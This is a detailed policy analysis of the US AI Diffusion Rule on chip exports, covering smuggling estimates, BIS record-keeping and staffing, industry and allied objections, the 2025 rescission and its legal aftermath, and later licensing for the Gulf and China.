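A small part of Epoch's total consists of chips below the rule's threshold, and the largest known example is Nvidia's H20. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, roughly 1 percent of the world's stock, before the United States restricted them in April 2025. Leaving them out would hardly change the shares.

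### Why the records would not have added up to one total

BIS asked for quantities and types of chips, but not for serial numbers. If investigators had found an H100 in Shenzhen, they could not have looked up which buyer had reported it. They would have had to ask Nvidia or the server maker for the name of the first buyer, as they would have without the rule.

A record in the owner's name can leave out the company that controls the chips. Epoch AI notes that technology companies own some clusters jointly with outside investors or data-center developers, often through a company set up for the purpose. If a French investment fund owned 20,000 H100s that a cloud company ran in Finland, the certificate sent to BIS would have named only the fund.

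The August accounting had no cutoff date, so companies would not all have counted their chips on the same day. If one company sold 5,000 chips to another on July 10, and the buyer counted on June 30 while the seller counted on July 31, the chips would have appeared in neither inventory, because the buyer counted before the sale and the seller counted after it.

Chips bought before 2025 would have appeared only in approved companies' reports. A university in Brazil with 500 A100s from 2022 would not have had to file anything unless it sold them or moved them abroad. This gap would have shrunk over time, since each new generation of chips is faster and owners retire the old ones.

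The records would have left out companies that bought chips only for data centers in the United States, however large those companies grew. They could have included the size of a cluster in Jakarta but not of one in Memphis. At the end of 2025, xAI had about as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates smugglers had moved to China in total.

The records would not have covered Chinese-made chips. BIS could argue that the foreign direct product rule applied to some of Huawei's chips because they were made with US technology, but it could not realistically expect Huawei's customers to submit certificates. Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the main source of AI computing power in China.

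Ownership records would not have shown who used rented chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, mostly rent their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and CoreWeave, so the records would have listed those chips under the cloud companies. BIS warned cloud companies about foreign customers who trained very large models on rented chips. It told them to ask whether these customers meant to take the model abroad, but did not tell them to report the answer.

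### How many chips smugglers moved

Smuggled chips are a small share of the world's stock but a large share of China's, and they were the main reason BIS gave for the rule. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the first detailed estimate in June 2025 (CNAS 2025). In it, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They multiplied the number of sellers that journalists had found in China by a range for what each might sell in a year. The press reports behind the estimate, as CNAS describes them, include a single $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s and the arrest in Singapore of three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million.

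Epoch AI repeated the exercise in April 2026 and added a second method. For the second, it listed every public allegation of chips leaving the legal supply chain, lowered the total to allow for claims that might be false, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its central guess, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, was that about a quarter of smuggling had been detected. This method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, while the first method, counting sellers, gave about 700,000. The combined estimate had a median of 660,000 and a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is about 3 percent of the world's stock, a third of China's, and 13 times what the Diffusion Rule would have let a typical Tier 2 country license in three years.

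The agreement between the two methods is encouraging but deserves only limited weight, because some of the same chips probably appear in both and the count of sellers draws on CNAS. Two unproven cases also account for 252,000 of the about 282,000 H100-equivalents in the list of allegations.

Trade statistics point the same way without relying on sellers or prosecutors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That gap of more than $3 billion is large, though countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons and not every server contains AI chips. On a much smaller scale, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to find 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutions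 had bought between July 2025 and January 2026.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long maintained that there was no evidence of diversion. Quartz reports that Huang argued the servers weigh nearly two tons and are easy to track, but that the head of BIS contradicted him. A server's weight makes it hard to hide, but does not show where it went after its first delivery.

### Which cases the records might have exposed

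In the larger of the two big cases, prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, a US server maker, of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through another company, which sent servers on to China. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. If the intermediary was in a Tier 2 country, sales on that scale would have been almost three times the country's three-year allocation, so the company would have had to seek approval as a data-center operator and open its sites to inspection. An inspection would probably have shown that, as the indictment alleges, the company could not have stored or used most of what it bought.

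The rule's timing would have limited its effect. According to the indictment, $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until May 15.

The second case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore with data centers in Malaysia. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Nobody has shown that they went to China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did. Under the rule, BIS could have made the same comparison every six months if the company had national approval. The case also shows that a manufacturer can make such a comparison without a government rule, at least for its own products.

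Smaller cases would have been much harder to detect. A plea agreement involving a company called Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, and allegations against another, ALX Solutions, cover about 1,600. A single foreign buyer could have received about 1,700 in a year under the exception for small purchases. BIS would have had the buyer's name and probably the quantity, which would have given investigators somewhere to start, but no later report would have shown whether the chips were still there. If a smuggler bought chips from a dealer inside the United States, the purchase itself required no filing.

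These examples suggest that the records would have worked best against large diversions through companies that claimed to run data centers. Most of the chips known to have been diverted went that way, although journalists and prosecutors are also most likely to find large cases. The records would have served as evidence only if there were staff to compare them.

### The extra work and the people to do it

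The Bureau of Industry and Security expected 800 additional submissions, or only about five for each Tier 2 country. Every shipment under the small-order exception needed its own certificate, so a few active server dealers could have accounted for all 800.

Matching the records would have taken more work than receiving them. License applications, emailed certificates and customs declarations would have arrived separately, and companies would have had to send the January and July reports to an office in Washington in a marked package. BIS did not describe a database to combine these records, or a common identifier for companies or data centers.

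BIS had only 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024, up from 403 in fiscal 2013, according to GAO, which recommended that Commerce start planning its workforce for the long term. BIS employees controlled exports of many kinds of goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts. In fiscal 2025, one BIS office answered 35,516 questions from exporters by phone and email, nearly 5,000 more than the year before, according to the agency's *FY 2025 Annual Report*.

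Licensing slowed in 2025, the year the rule would have taken effect. Transport Topics reports that members of the Semiconductor Industry Association waited an average of 76 days for chip export licenses in the first half of that year, even for exports to allies such as Canada and Japan. In fiscal 2023, when BIS handled nearly 38,000 applications, the average for all licenses was 38 days. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) attributes the slowdown over 2025 and early 2026 to staff turnover and a long government shutdown, among other causes. The rule would probably have lengthened the wait by sending every large Tier 2 order through the same office.

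Checking chips in person takes still more staff. BIS does this through end-use checks, which the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General divides into checks on a buyer before BIS grants a license and visits after delivery to verify that the goods are where they should be. According to a bill in Congress summarized by Congress.wiki (2025), BIS had carried out checks in 60 countries but had only 11 export control officers abroad in 2025. In July 2026, Kessler (2026), the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee that BIS had 299 enforcement positions and 25 enforcement officials overseas, who had "more cases and leads than they can handle".

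Suppose 20 approved companies each had five data centers in Tier 2. Visiting every site once a year would mean 100 visits, or four for each of the 25 officials. This would have been difficult, because a useful visit involves counting thousands of chips in locked racks, and the same officials had to check every other kind of controlled export. They could instead have visited a sample of the sites where the suppliers' figures did not match the company's own. The twice-yearly reports would have helped them choose those sites even if many reports contained errors.

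The Trump administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 would raise the enforcement unit's funding from $122 million to $301 million and its positions from 299 to 669, with 65 officials overseas, according to Kessler. For BIS as a whole, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report a request for $450 million and 1,077 positions, including 38 engineers who would help decide which products need a license. An agency of that size could have used the Diffusion Rule's records much better than BIS could when it wrote the rule.

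### How analysts judged the value of monitoring

Few analysts assessed the rule mainly as a way to count chips. The Carnegie Endowment described it as a compromise among the aims of control, promotion and leverage. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim, 2025), a paper for the research organization RAND, also treats computing power as leverage over how AI spreads around the world. In both accounts, recording who had the chips was a means of running the policy.

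Rhodium Group came closest to treating reporting as central to the rule. It argued that by restricting chips everywhere and then offering ways around the restriction, BIS gained the power to make data-center companies track their chips worldwide and report on them regularly. The coverage estimate partly supports this argument. Approvals account for almost all the chips that BIS could have counted, and few companies would have accepted the reporting duties if they could have bought the same chips freely. But the restriction gave BIS no such power over companies that were content to build in the United States and Tier 1, where most of the chips were.

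In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Anthropic urged the administration to keep and strengthen the rule, which it called essential to curbing chip smuggling. Anthropic had a commercial interest, since the rule would have constrained some of its foreign competitors. But the large known smuggling cases give its argument some support, because they ran through countries where an ordinary buyer needed no license.

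Critics mainly objected that the rule imposed too much control for what it achieved. CSIS called it a "sweeping, interventionist framework" that dictated who could import chips, how many, where they could install them and how they had to secure them. A government that only wanted a count could have asked for much less, such as requiring Nvidia and its competitors to report their sales by customer and destination, without capping anyone's purchases. Such reports would have covered US buyers too, though they would not have shown where the chips went after the first sale.

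Public estimates weaken the case for part of the reporting as well. Epoch AI can already estimate how many chips Google or Microsoft owns without any filing to BIS, so company totals would mostly have made those estimates more precise. Epoch does not try to locate all those chips by country, and it lists a significant minority of the world's stock under "Other" owners. Reports from Tier 2 data centers would have helped fill both gaps. They would have covered perhaps a twentieth of the world's chips, but they would have included many of the places where officials most suspected diversion.

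Another criticism is that locating chips is the wrong goal if customers can rent them from abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers, as banks do. The customer lists from companies with national approval would have identified some of them, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the three largest cloud companies, would not have had to send any lists under universal approval.

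## Why the rule was withdrawn, and what "rescinded" meant in law

Opponents of the rule mostly objected to its limits on sales and its ranking of countries, and Commerce's reasons for withdrawing it had little to do with how well it would have counted chips. The withdrawal was not inevitable. In early 2025, CSIS thought the Trump administration would more likely than not embrace and expand the rule, and some officials considered tightening it.

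### Chip makers and cloud companies

Nvidia objected on the day BIS released the rule. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, called the rule a "regulatory morass" drafted in secret and complained that it would control technology already found in gaming computers. The license requirement did cover gaming cards such as the RTX 4090, but an exception would have let sellers ship them anywhere outside Tier 3. Finkle also complained that the government was trying to rig the market. That complaint applies better to data-center chips, because the caps limited how many Nvidia could sell and to whom.

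Oracle's executive vice president, Ken Glueck, attacked the rule in blog posts on December 19, January 5 and February 4. He warned that the rule would shrink the market for American chip companies by 80 percent and hand it to China. That figure is hard to defend. According to data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by CSIS, the United States and its Tier 1 partners had more than 75 percent of the world's AI data-center capacity. If chip sales roughly follow capacity, American companies could have lost every sale in Tier 2 and still kept three quarters of the market.

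Oracle had a stronger case about its own plans. It intended to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS expected to put it over the limit of 7 percent of a company's computing power in any one Tier 2 country. CSIS's estimate of $1.25 billion for 50,000 H100s implies a price of $25,000 each. If Oracle had spent half of its investment on H100s at that price, it would have had 130,000 in Malaysia and would have needed about 1.9 million worldwide to stay within 7 percent. It could have reached that total by building in Tier 1, but only with a great deal of new investment. National approval for Malaysia might have been easier, since that allowance would have reached 170,000 H100s in the second quarter of 2026. But BIS had set itself no deadline for deciding on national approvals, which would have made it hard to plan a multibillion-dollar project around one.

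Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that the caps would make customers in Tier 2 countries doubt that they could rely on American suppliers. He compared the likely result to 5G mobile networks, where Chinese companies had won much of the world market. His argument is somewhat credible because Microsoft might well have gained from the rule. SemiAnalysis put "Microsoft Regulatory Capture" in the title of its analysis.

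CSIS explains how the large American cloud companies could have gained. In its example, a Malaysian developer borrows heavily to build a data center for the newest chips. Its loan payments come due while it waits for national approval, and it earns nothing from the empty racks. An American company with universal approval can fill them at once, so the developer leases the building to that company. CSIS expected this to happen often enough to leave American companies in control of much of the computing power in Tier 2.

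BIS described the rule's purpose in almost the opposite terms from the rule's critics. In the official summary, BIS (2025) wrote that the new exceptions and approvals would "facilitate" exports to buyers in countries that raised no security concerns. That description was fair for a buyer in Saudi Arabia, who had needed a license since 2023, but strange for a buyer in Poland or Brazil, who had usually not needed one.

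### Governments in Tier 2

BIS put 10 of the European Union's 27 members in Tier 1 and the other 17 in Tier 2. Two senior members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected the day the rule was released, saying that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The split would also have restricted trade within the EU's single market, where goods move freely. A German company would have needed a US license or exception to sell H100 servers to a Polish one.

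Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had been among the firmest supporters of US security policy since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and CSIS expected them to resent their exclusion "bitterly". The likely defense of the exclusion is that BIS was judging how well a government could stop diversion, and that even a loyal ally can have weak export enforcement. But BIS never published its assessments, so the Polish government could not have known what to fix.

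CSIS said some supporters of the rule overlooked the data centers that countries outside Tier 1 were building. These supporters had played down the harm on the grounds that few of those countries had large AI data centers. Malaysia's data-center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and nearly half of that was designed for advanced Nvidia chips. India had about 3,000 megawatts planned. An H100 needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a country cap of 50,000 would have used about 75 megawatts, or 2 percent of Malaysia's planned capacity. Approved companies could have filled some of the remainder, but a Malaysian company without approval could not have.

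The strongest reply from the rule's supporters also concerned Malaysia. CSIS expected ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027, about 18 percent of the country's projected capacity and enough to power about 420,000 H100s. A Chinese company training models on American chips in Malaysia was close to what the rule was meant to prevent, so its drafters would have counted the loss of that business as a success.

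CSIS also raised the issue of national pride, since even a country that was never likely to lead in AI could resent being told that it was not allowed to try. BIS had said openly that it wanted to keep approved companies in Tier 2 about a year behind the most advanced clusters, and CSIS thought governments would remember this long after the caps had changed.

### Whether buyers would have turned to China

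The most common strategic objection to the rule was that buyers would switch to Chinese chips. For the first few years, that prediction was probably wrong. CSIS criticized the rule but gives evidence against the prediction. Huawei's Ascend 910B performed 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, compared with 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best chip. SemiAnalysis projected that China would make 1.8 million Ascend chips by the end of 2025, while American companies installed 14.3 million AI chips, most of them faster, in the United States alone. Chinese buyers would have wanted most of Huawei's output.

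CSIS was more worried that countries that felt dependent on Washington's goodwill would gradually turn to alternatives. They might design modest AI chips of their own or share computing power with their neighbors. Their developers might build on Chinese models with published weights, which requires no American approval and much less computing power than training a new model. This could happen even if Huawei never matched Nvidia, as long as the alternatives became good enough that switching to them was less of a burden than complying with US rules.

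Nobody can test that prediction, because the caps never took effect. How much it should have counted against the rule depends largely on how soon one expected the decisive advances in AI. Someone who expected them within two or three years could accept a rival chip industry in the 2030s in exchange for near-term control. CSIS acknowledged this reasoning but thought the caps would be self-defeating if the United States wanted lasting control.

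### Objections to the caps and objections to the reporting

Most of these complaints were about the rule's caps, and few were about its reporting requirements.

| Objection | Part of the rule responsible | Would reporting alone have caused the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| American companies would lose sales in Tier 2 | Country caps and allowances | Only if buyers refused to report |
| Oracle could not complete its plans in Malaysia | The 7 percent limit | No |
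| Poland was ranked below Germany | The three country groups | Not if both had the same duties |
| Buyers would turn to Chinese technology | Caps, and fear of tighter ones | Much less |
| Companies faced too much paperwork | Licenses, security standards and reports | Yes |

Some critics did object to the reporting. Glueck complained about the draft rule's certifications and twice-yearly reports. CSIS counted 19 requirements for universal approval, including staff vetting, secure disposal and reports on installed chips. It thought the burden would be uneven, because large American cloud companies already had security teams and monitoring systems that a new company in Indonesia would have to build. National applicants also had to show that they were reducing their dependence on Chinese suppliers, which could mean replacing network equipment.

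The public comments might have shown how many companies objected to the reports themselves. BIS's docket for the rule, BIS-2025-0001, had 67 comments in mid-May 2025, a small number for a regulation that affected almost every country. One commenter, Anthropic, wanted to require licenses for more Tier 2 purchases, which would also have improved the records.

No prominent critic seems to have proposed keeping the same reports without the caps. Microsoft came closest when Smith told a Senate committee in May 2025 that the government should drop the quantity limits but keep the security standards for data centers. Those standards were part of the same approval as the chip reports, but Smith was arguing for security, not for counting chips. CSIS wanted to raise the caps for countries with large data-center plans and improve the records. It suggested that BIS collect TPP figures automatically,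 with a standard electronic format for company reports and real-time information on where chips were installed.

Reporting without caps could have worked if BIS had kept the license requirement. An Indian cloud company could then have either applied for a license for every order and waited up to 90 days, or sent two reports a year and received its chips immediately. A company that ordered often would probably have chosen the reports. The incentive to report would have been weaker than under the caps, since a patient company could have kept buying under licenses forever, but BIS would at least have known the size of each order.

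### The announcement of May 13, 2025

The Trump administration had made its general view of the rule clear before it acted. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, quotes a BIS statement that called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one. The formal announcement came in a press release two days before most of the duties were to begin, the same week the comment period closed.

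In the press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the new requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status." Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, observed that these reasons matched the industry's criticisms. BIS did not discuss the aim of seeing where chips were or suggest another way to achieve it, but it did issue guidance the same day to help sellers recognize diversion.

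Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, effective immediately. The rescission itself did not take effect at once, and BIS changed how it described this within days. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes that BIS published an updated press release by May 16. *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, appears to be based on the earlier version.

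| Subject | Earlier version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| What Commerce had done | "initiated a rescission" | "announced a rescission" |
| What BIS would publish next | A Federal Register notice | A regulation |

The earlier verb suggests that a legal process had begun, while the later one means only that Commerce had announced a plan. "Regulation" is also more exact than "notice", because agencies publish many notices in the Federal Register that change no law, and BIS had to amend its regulations to remove a license requirement. BIS may only have been tidying its language, but the updated version describes what had happened more accurately.

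### Eighteen months of a rule that nobody enforced

BIS then tried at least once to complete the rescission. In its spring 2025 agenda, it renamed the original rulemaking "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS wrote in the agenda entry that it intended to rescind "portions" of the rule and replace it with a more streamlined one. BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, then withdrew it on March 13.

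In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the press release was itself a rule. The question matters because the Congressional Review Act requires an agency to send a new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress can then pass a resolution to cancel the rule, though the President can veto that resolution.

GAO answered in May 2026 by treating the two parts of the press release separately. Pillsbury explains that GAO considered the promised rescission too early to review, because Commerce had only described what it meant to do. But the instruction not to enforce applied to every company and all future shipments, so it set aside the rule's licensing and reporting duties. GAO cited Commerce's argument that its action would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties" as evidence that the instruction was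 more than an internal matter. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concludes that no exception to the act applied. Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record.

The decision did not bring the Diffusion Rule back into use. As Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) point out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything. But the decision left companies less sure of their legal position. Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer had sent 4,000 H100s to a Polish cloud company in June 2025 without a license. BIS had said that it would not object, but the regulations still required a license. The government normally has five years to bring an export case, so it could bring this one until June 2030, well into the next presidential term. Pillsbury thought companies had reasonably relied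 on the press release but still advised them to consider the risk. Other companies could also have been at legal risk, because US export law forbids anyone to service, finance or resell goods that they know were exported illegally.

### The older requirement that BIS had moved

Non-enforcement caused a more serious problem for a 2023 requirement that the Trump administration wanted to keep. That requirement depended on where a buyer had its headquarters, and it was the main legal barrier to a Chinese company buying H100s through a Malaysian subsidiary.

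BIS had originally put this requirement in section 744.23 of its regulations, which deals with particular users and uses. The Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips to section 742.6, as part of the new worldwide requirement. This made sense in January 2025, because a seller who needed a license for every buyer in the world did not need a separate requirement for Chinese subsidiaries. Four months later, Commerce told its officials to ignore the Diffusion Rule, but the older requirement for those chips now existed only in text that the Diffusion Rule had added.

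A literal reading led to an absurd result. Because BIS had left the requirement for the next category down, 3A090.b, in section 744.23, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary would have needed a license for those weaker chips but not for H100s. Kirkland & Ellis told clients in May 2025 that the earlier rules remained in effect, including the one for companies with Chinese parents. But exporters kept asking, and BIS took a year to answer publicly.

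BIS answered on Sunday, May 31, 2026, that the requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States, because it was older than the Diffusion Rule and the policy of non-enforcement covered only what the Diffusion Rule had added. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, read this as confirmation that the 2023 requirement had never lapsed. BIS also told "bona fide operators" of data centers that the guidance did not oblige them to stop using or servicing chips they already had. Rosenbaum and Levitt note that BIS did not define the term or say how long this position would last.

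The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued that Commerce had partly suspended its controls on Chinese companies abroad (FDD, 2026). It also took the guidance's permission to keep using chips as a sign that American companies had sold some illicitly. The inference about illicit sales is plausible but unproven, since BIS might have wanted only to avoid disrupting data centers while it dealt with questions about ownership. Trump administration officials disputed that there had been any gap, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Tech Times describes the possible gap as 18 months long, but only about twelve and a half months separate the announcement from the guidance.

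BIS could not have settled the argument from its own records, because a seller in Taiwan who thought no license was needed would have filed nothing. If Chinese subsidiaries did buy H100s this way, the evidence is in the sellers' files.

The table shows what a seller of H100 servers in Taiwan needed for a large order at each stage. The entries apply to buyers that had no approval as data-center companies and, apart from the Chinese subsidiary, no foreign parent.

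| Buyer | In 2024 | In the regulations, May 15, 2025 to November 18, 2026 | As BIS enforced them in that period | From November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German company | Nothing | Exception AIA, with a certificate | Nothing | Nothing |
| Malaysian company | Nothing | License | Nothing | License |
| Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary | License | License | License, though some exporters were unsure until May 31, 2026 | License |
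| Saudi company | License | License | License | License |

The Saudi requirement had the same weakness as the one for Chinese subsidiaries, because BIS had replaced the old list of countries with the word "worldwide". BIS wrote in its guidance that it would not enforce destination requirements when the buyer had no link to Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Read alone, that sentence would have meant that a Saudi company didn't need a license. BIS cannot have meant this, since Commerce was still approving individual sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in late 2025.

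### The formal rescission and what it left in place

BIS finally amended the regulations on November 19, 2026, exactly a year after Warren's request to GAO. The law firm Wiley agrees with Morrison Foerster that this made the rescission formal (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The amendment appeared near the end of a list of changes in a regulation mainly about Chinese companies renting chips abroad, and BIS did not mention the Diffusion Rule in its press release. In that release, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the new regulation, an unusual arrangement for an export rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described the regulation as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

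As of December 2026, the worldwide license requirement is gone from the regulations, but parts of the Diffusion Rule remain. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed "most" of it, including several license exceptions and the controls on AI model weights. BIS kept ACM, the exception for factories and warehouses, and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing chips. The new regulation is an interim final rule, so it is already in force, although BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

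Because the foreign direct product rule still applies worldwide, US export law now covers an H100 server made in Taiwan and sold to an ordinary German company, even though the sale needs no license. The seller must therefore keep its records of the sale in case BIS asks for them, but does not have to send BIS anything.

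## What could no longer be seen after May 2025, and what has replaced it

Commerce dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, before most of its reports were due, so BIS mainly lost records that companies would have made later. By December 2026, approved data-center companies would have sent three inventories and three full chip accountings. Sellers would have filed license applications, notices and certificates covering more than eighteen months of sales.

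BIS could still recover some of this information. A server maker in Taiwan presumably has its 2025 invoices, and BIS could ask how many H100s it sold to a company in Malaysia. But an invoice does not show whether the chips were still in that company's data center a year later, and a company that did not count its chips in June 2025 cannot go back and do so now.

How much could no longer be seen depends on which sales still needed a license. The law firm Baker McKenzie concluded that, for compliance purposes, the May 2025 announcement appeared to return the regulations to where they had stood before the Diffusion Rule. Sellers therefore still needed a license for sales to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and to any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

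### Lost and surviving records, by destination

The table compares the Diffusion Rule as written with the licensing that continued after May 2025.

| Destination | Listed in D:1, D:4 or D:5? | Records lost | Records that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, Singapore, India | No | License applications for large orders, notices and certificates for small ones, reports from approved data centers, country totals | Applications for buyers with a Chinese parent; customs declarations for goods leaving the United States |
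| Saudi Arabia, UAE, Qatar | Yes, D:4 | Reports from approved data centers, country totals | License applications for nearly all data-center chips |
| Germany, Japan and other Tier 1 partners | No | Certificates naming owners of about 16,000 H100s or more | Same as for Malaysia |
| US companies' own data centers | Depends on the site; no for the United States | Company-wide totals, counts at Tier 2 sites, notices of new sites | Applications for sites in listed countries |

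BIS lost the most information about Malaysia and Singapore, judging by the number of suspicious shipments. When an ordinary Malaysian company placed a large order in Taiwan, BIS received no application. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), so the missing applications probably covered a great many chips.

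Singapore's missing records included those for Megaspeed, the cloud company that imported more equipment than Nvidia could find at its sites. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed.

The same kinds of records disappeared for India as for Malaysia, but fewer smuggling allegations involve Indian companies. The missing records would have shown more about how a large market was growing than about smuggling. The gap has also lasted longest for India, because BIS left India out when it restored licensing for five countries in November 2026.

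For the Gulf, BIS still received the most important document, the license application. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar are all in group D:4, so sellers still applied for licenses and BIS still learned the buyer, the quantity and the stated use. Those applications may have become less detailed. The Diffusion Rule had required a purchase order and a total in TPP, but BIS said it would not enforce the rule's "new compliance requirements", so a seller could reasonably have left both out. Without a firm order behind each application, the licensed quantities would again have been a loose upper limit on deliveries.

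BIS lost little information about the Tier 1 partners beyond a few certificates that didn't state quantities. It lost more about sales from those partners to countries outside the group, because a German company that sold servers to a Polish one, for example, normally no longer had to send BIS anything.

The largest loss of information, counted in chips, was about US companies' own fleets. It was also the least certain loss, because BIS would have received the totals of the world's largest chip owners only if they applied for universal approval. BIS had no export records for their chips in the United States before the rule and has none now.

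### The anti-diversion guidance of May 2025

BIS published advice on diversion alongside the rescission announcement, and the law firm Steptoe counts eleven warning signs in it. Baker McKenzie's summary includes buying patterns that changed after the first controls in October 2022, a delivery or installation address that the customer will not disclose, and a headquarters that is a lawyer's office or a virtual office. BIS also advised sellers to check when the customer was incorporated, who owns it, and whether its data center could run the equipment.

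That last check can be quite effective. Each H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, so an order of 4,000 needs around 6 megawatts. A buyer with a building that can supply only 1 megawatt either has another site it has not mentioned or does not intend to run the chips itself.

A seller who followed all the advice would have had the data center's address, ownership and capacity on file, which is much more than the AIA certificate required. BIS also suggested on-site or third-party audits. But the seller kept these records, and BIS did not set up regular reporting to the government. According to Akin, BIS encouraged companies to consider whether to add extra assurances to their existing paperwork, and treated a customer's refusal to provide them as a possible warning sign.

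The guidance still had some legal force. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, so a seller who ignored several of the published signs would find it harder to claim ignorance. This made the guidance more useful for prosecuting sellers after chips were diverted than for finding the chips.

A companion document from BIS may have made Huawei's Ascend chips harder to count. It warned that anyone who bought, used or serviced the 910B, 910C or 910D risked breaking US law, because BIS presumed that these chips had been made in violation of export controls. A Malaysian company that owned a few thousand of them, for example, would have had a good reason not to disclose them.

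### The Gulf approvals

Commerce planned to negotiate with individual countries instead of applying one framework to all, according to Digital Watch's *US scraps Biden AI chip export rule*. In November 2025, for example, Commerce allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

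CSIS's conversion of the Diffusion Rule's small-order limit implies that a GB300 has a TPP of at least 53,800. At that rate, each approval allowed at least 1.88 billion TPP, more than twice what the Diffusion Rule would have let either country license over three years without special assurances. A negotiated approval could far exceed that cap and still give officials more information than an ordinary license, which required no report after delivery.

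It is hard to judge how much more, because Commerce's announcement did not specify what the companies would report or how often. If G42 has to report its chips by site every quarter, BIS may now know more about them than it would have under national approval, but if the company only has to report a theft or a change of ownership, BIS may know less. Outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth. The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, listed the contents of its reports in the regulations, though with mistakes.

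The approvals are also specific to these buyers. A smaller Emirati company that received 2,000 H100s under an ordinary license would not have had the same duties unless BIS wrote them into its license.

### Chips sold to China

Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a license until April 2025, when the US government began to require one. That August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales in return for licenses. These payments could show the total value of the chips sold, but not where the chips were.

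In January 2026, BIS set more formal conditions for exporting stronger chips to China. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) followed President Trump's December 2025 announcement that Nvidia could sell the H200 there. Under the revised policy, BIS reviews license applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. The conditions in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) include enough supply for US customers, sufficient security procedures at the recipient, and independent US testing of each product's performance.

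As a side effect, the testing requirement can create a customs record. If chips made in Taiwan must go to an American laboratory before a Chinese buyer can have them, they then leave from an American port, and the exporter files a customs declaration. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* accordingly describes the policy as one for exports from the United States. The government can thus have both a license application and a customs record for a lawful H200 sale to Shanghai, but it has neither for the same sale from Taiwan to Germany.

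Another condition limits Chinese buyers to half the volume of a chip that US customers receive. To show compliance, a seller has to add up its US sales of the chip, a figure the Diffusion Rule did not require chip makers to report.

The policy also requires the seller to know its customer and to guard against unauthorized remote use. Officials learn more about the intended user from these conditions than they would from a shipment record. The conditions are less useful for confirming that the chips stay where they were delivered, because the application describes the recipient's plans and procedures before the sale. Smugglers do not apply for licenses, so none of this covers the chips that reach China illegally.

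### The replacement that Commerce dropped

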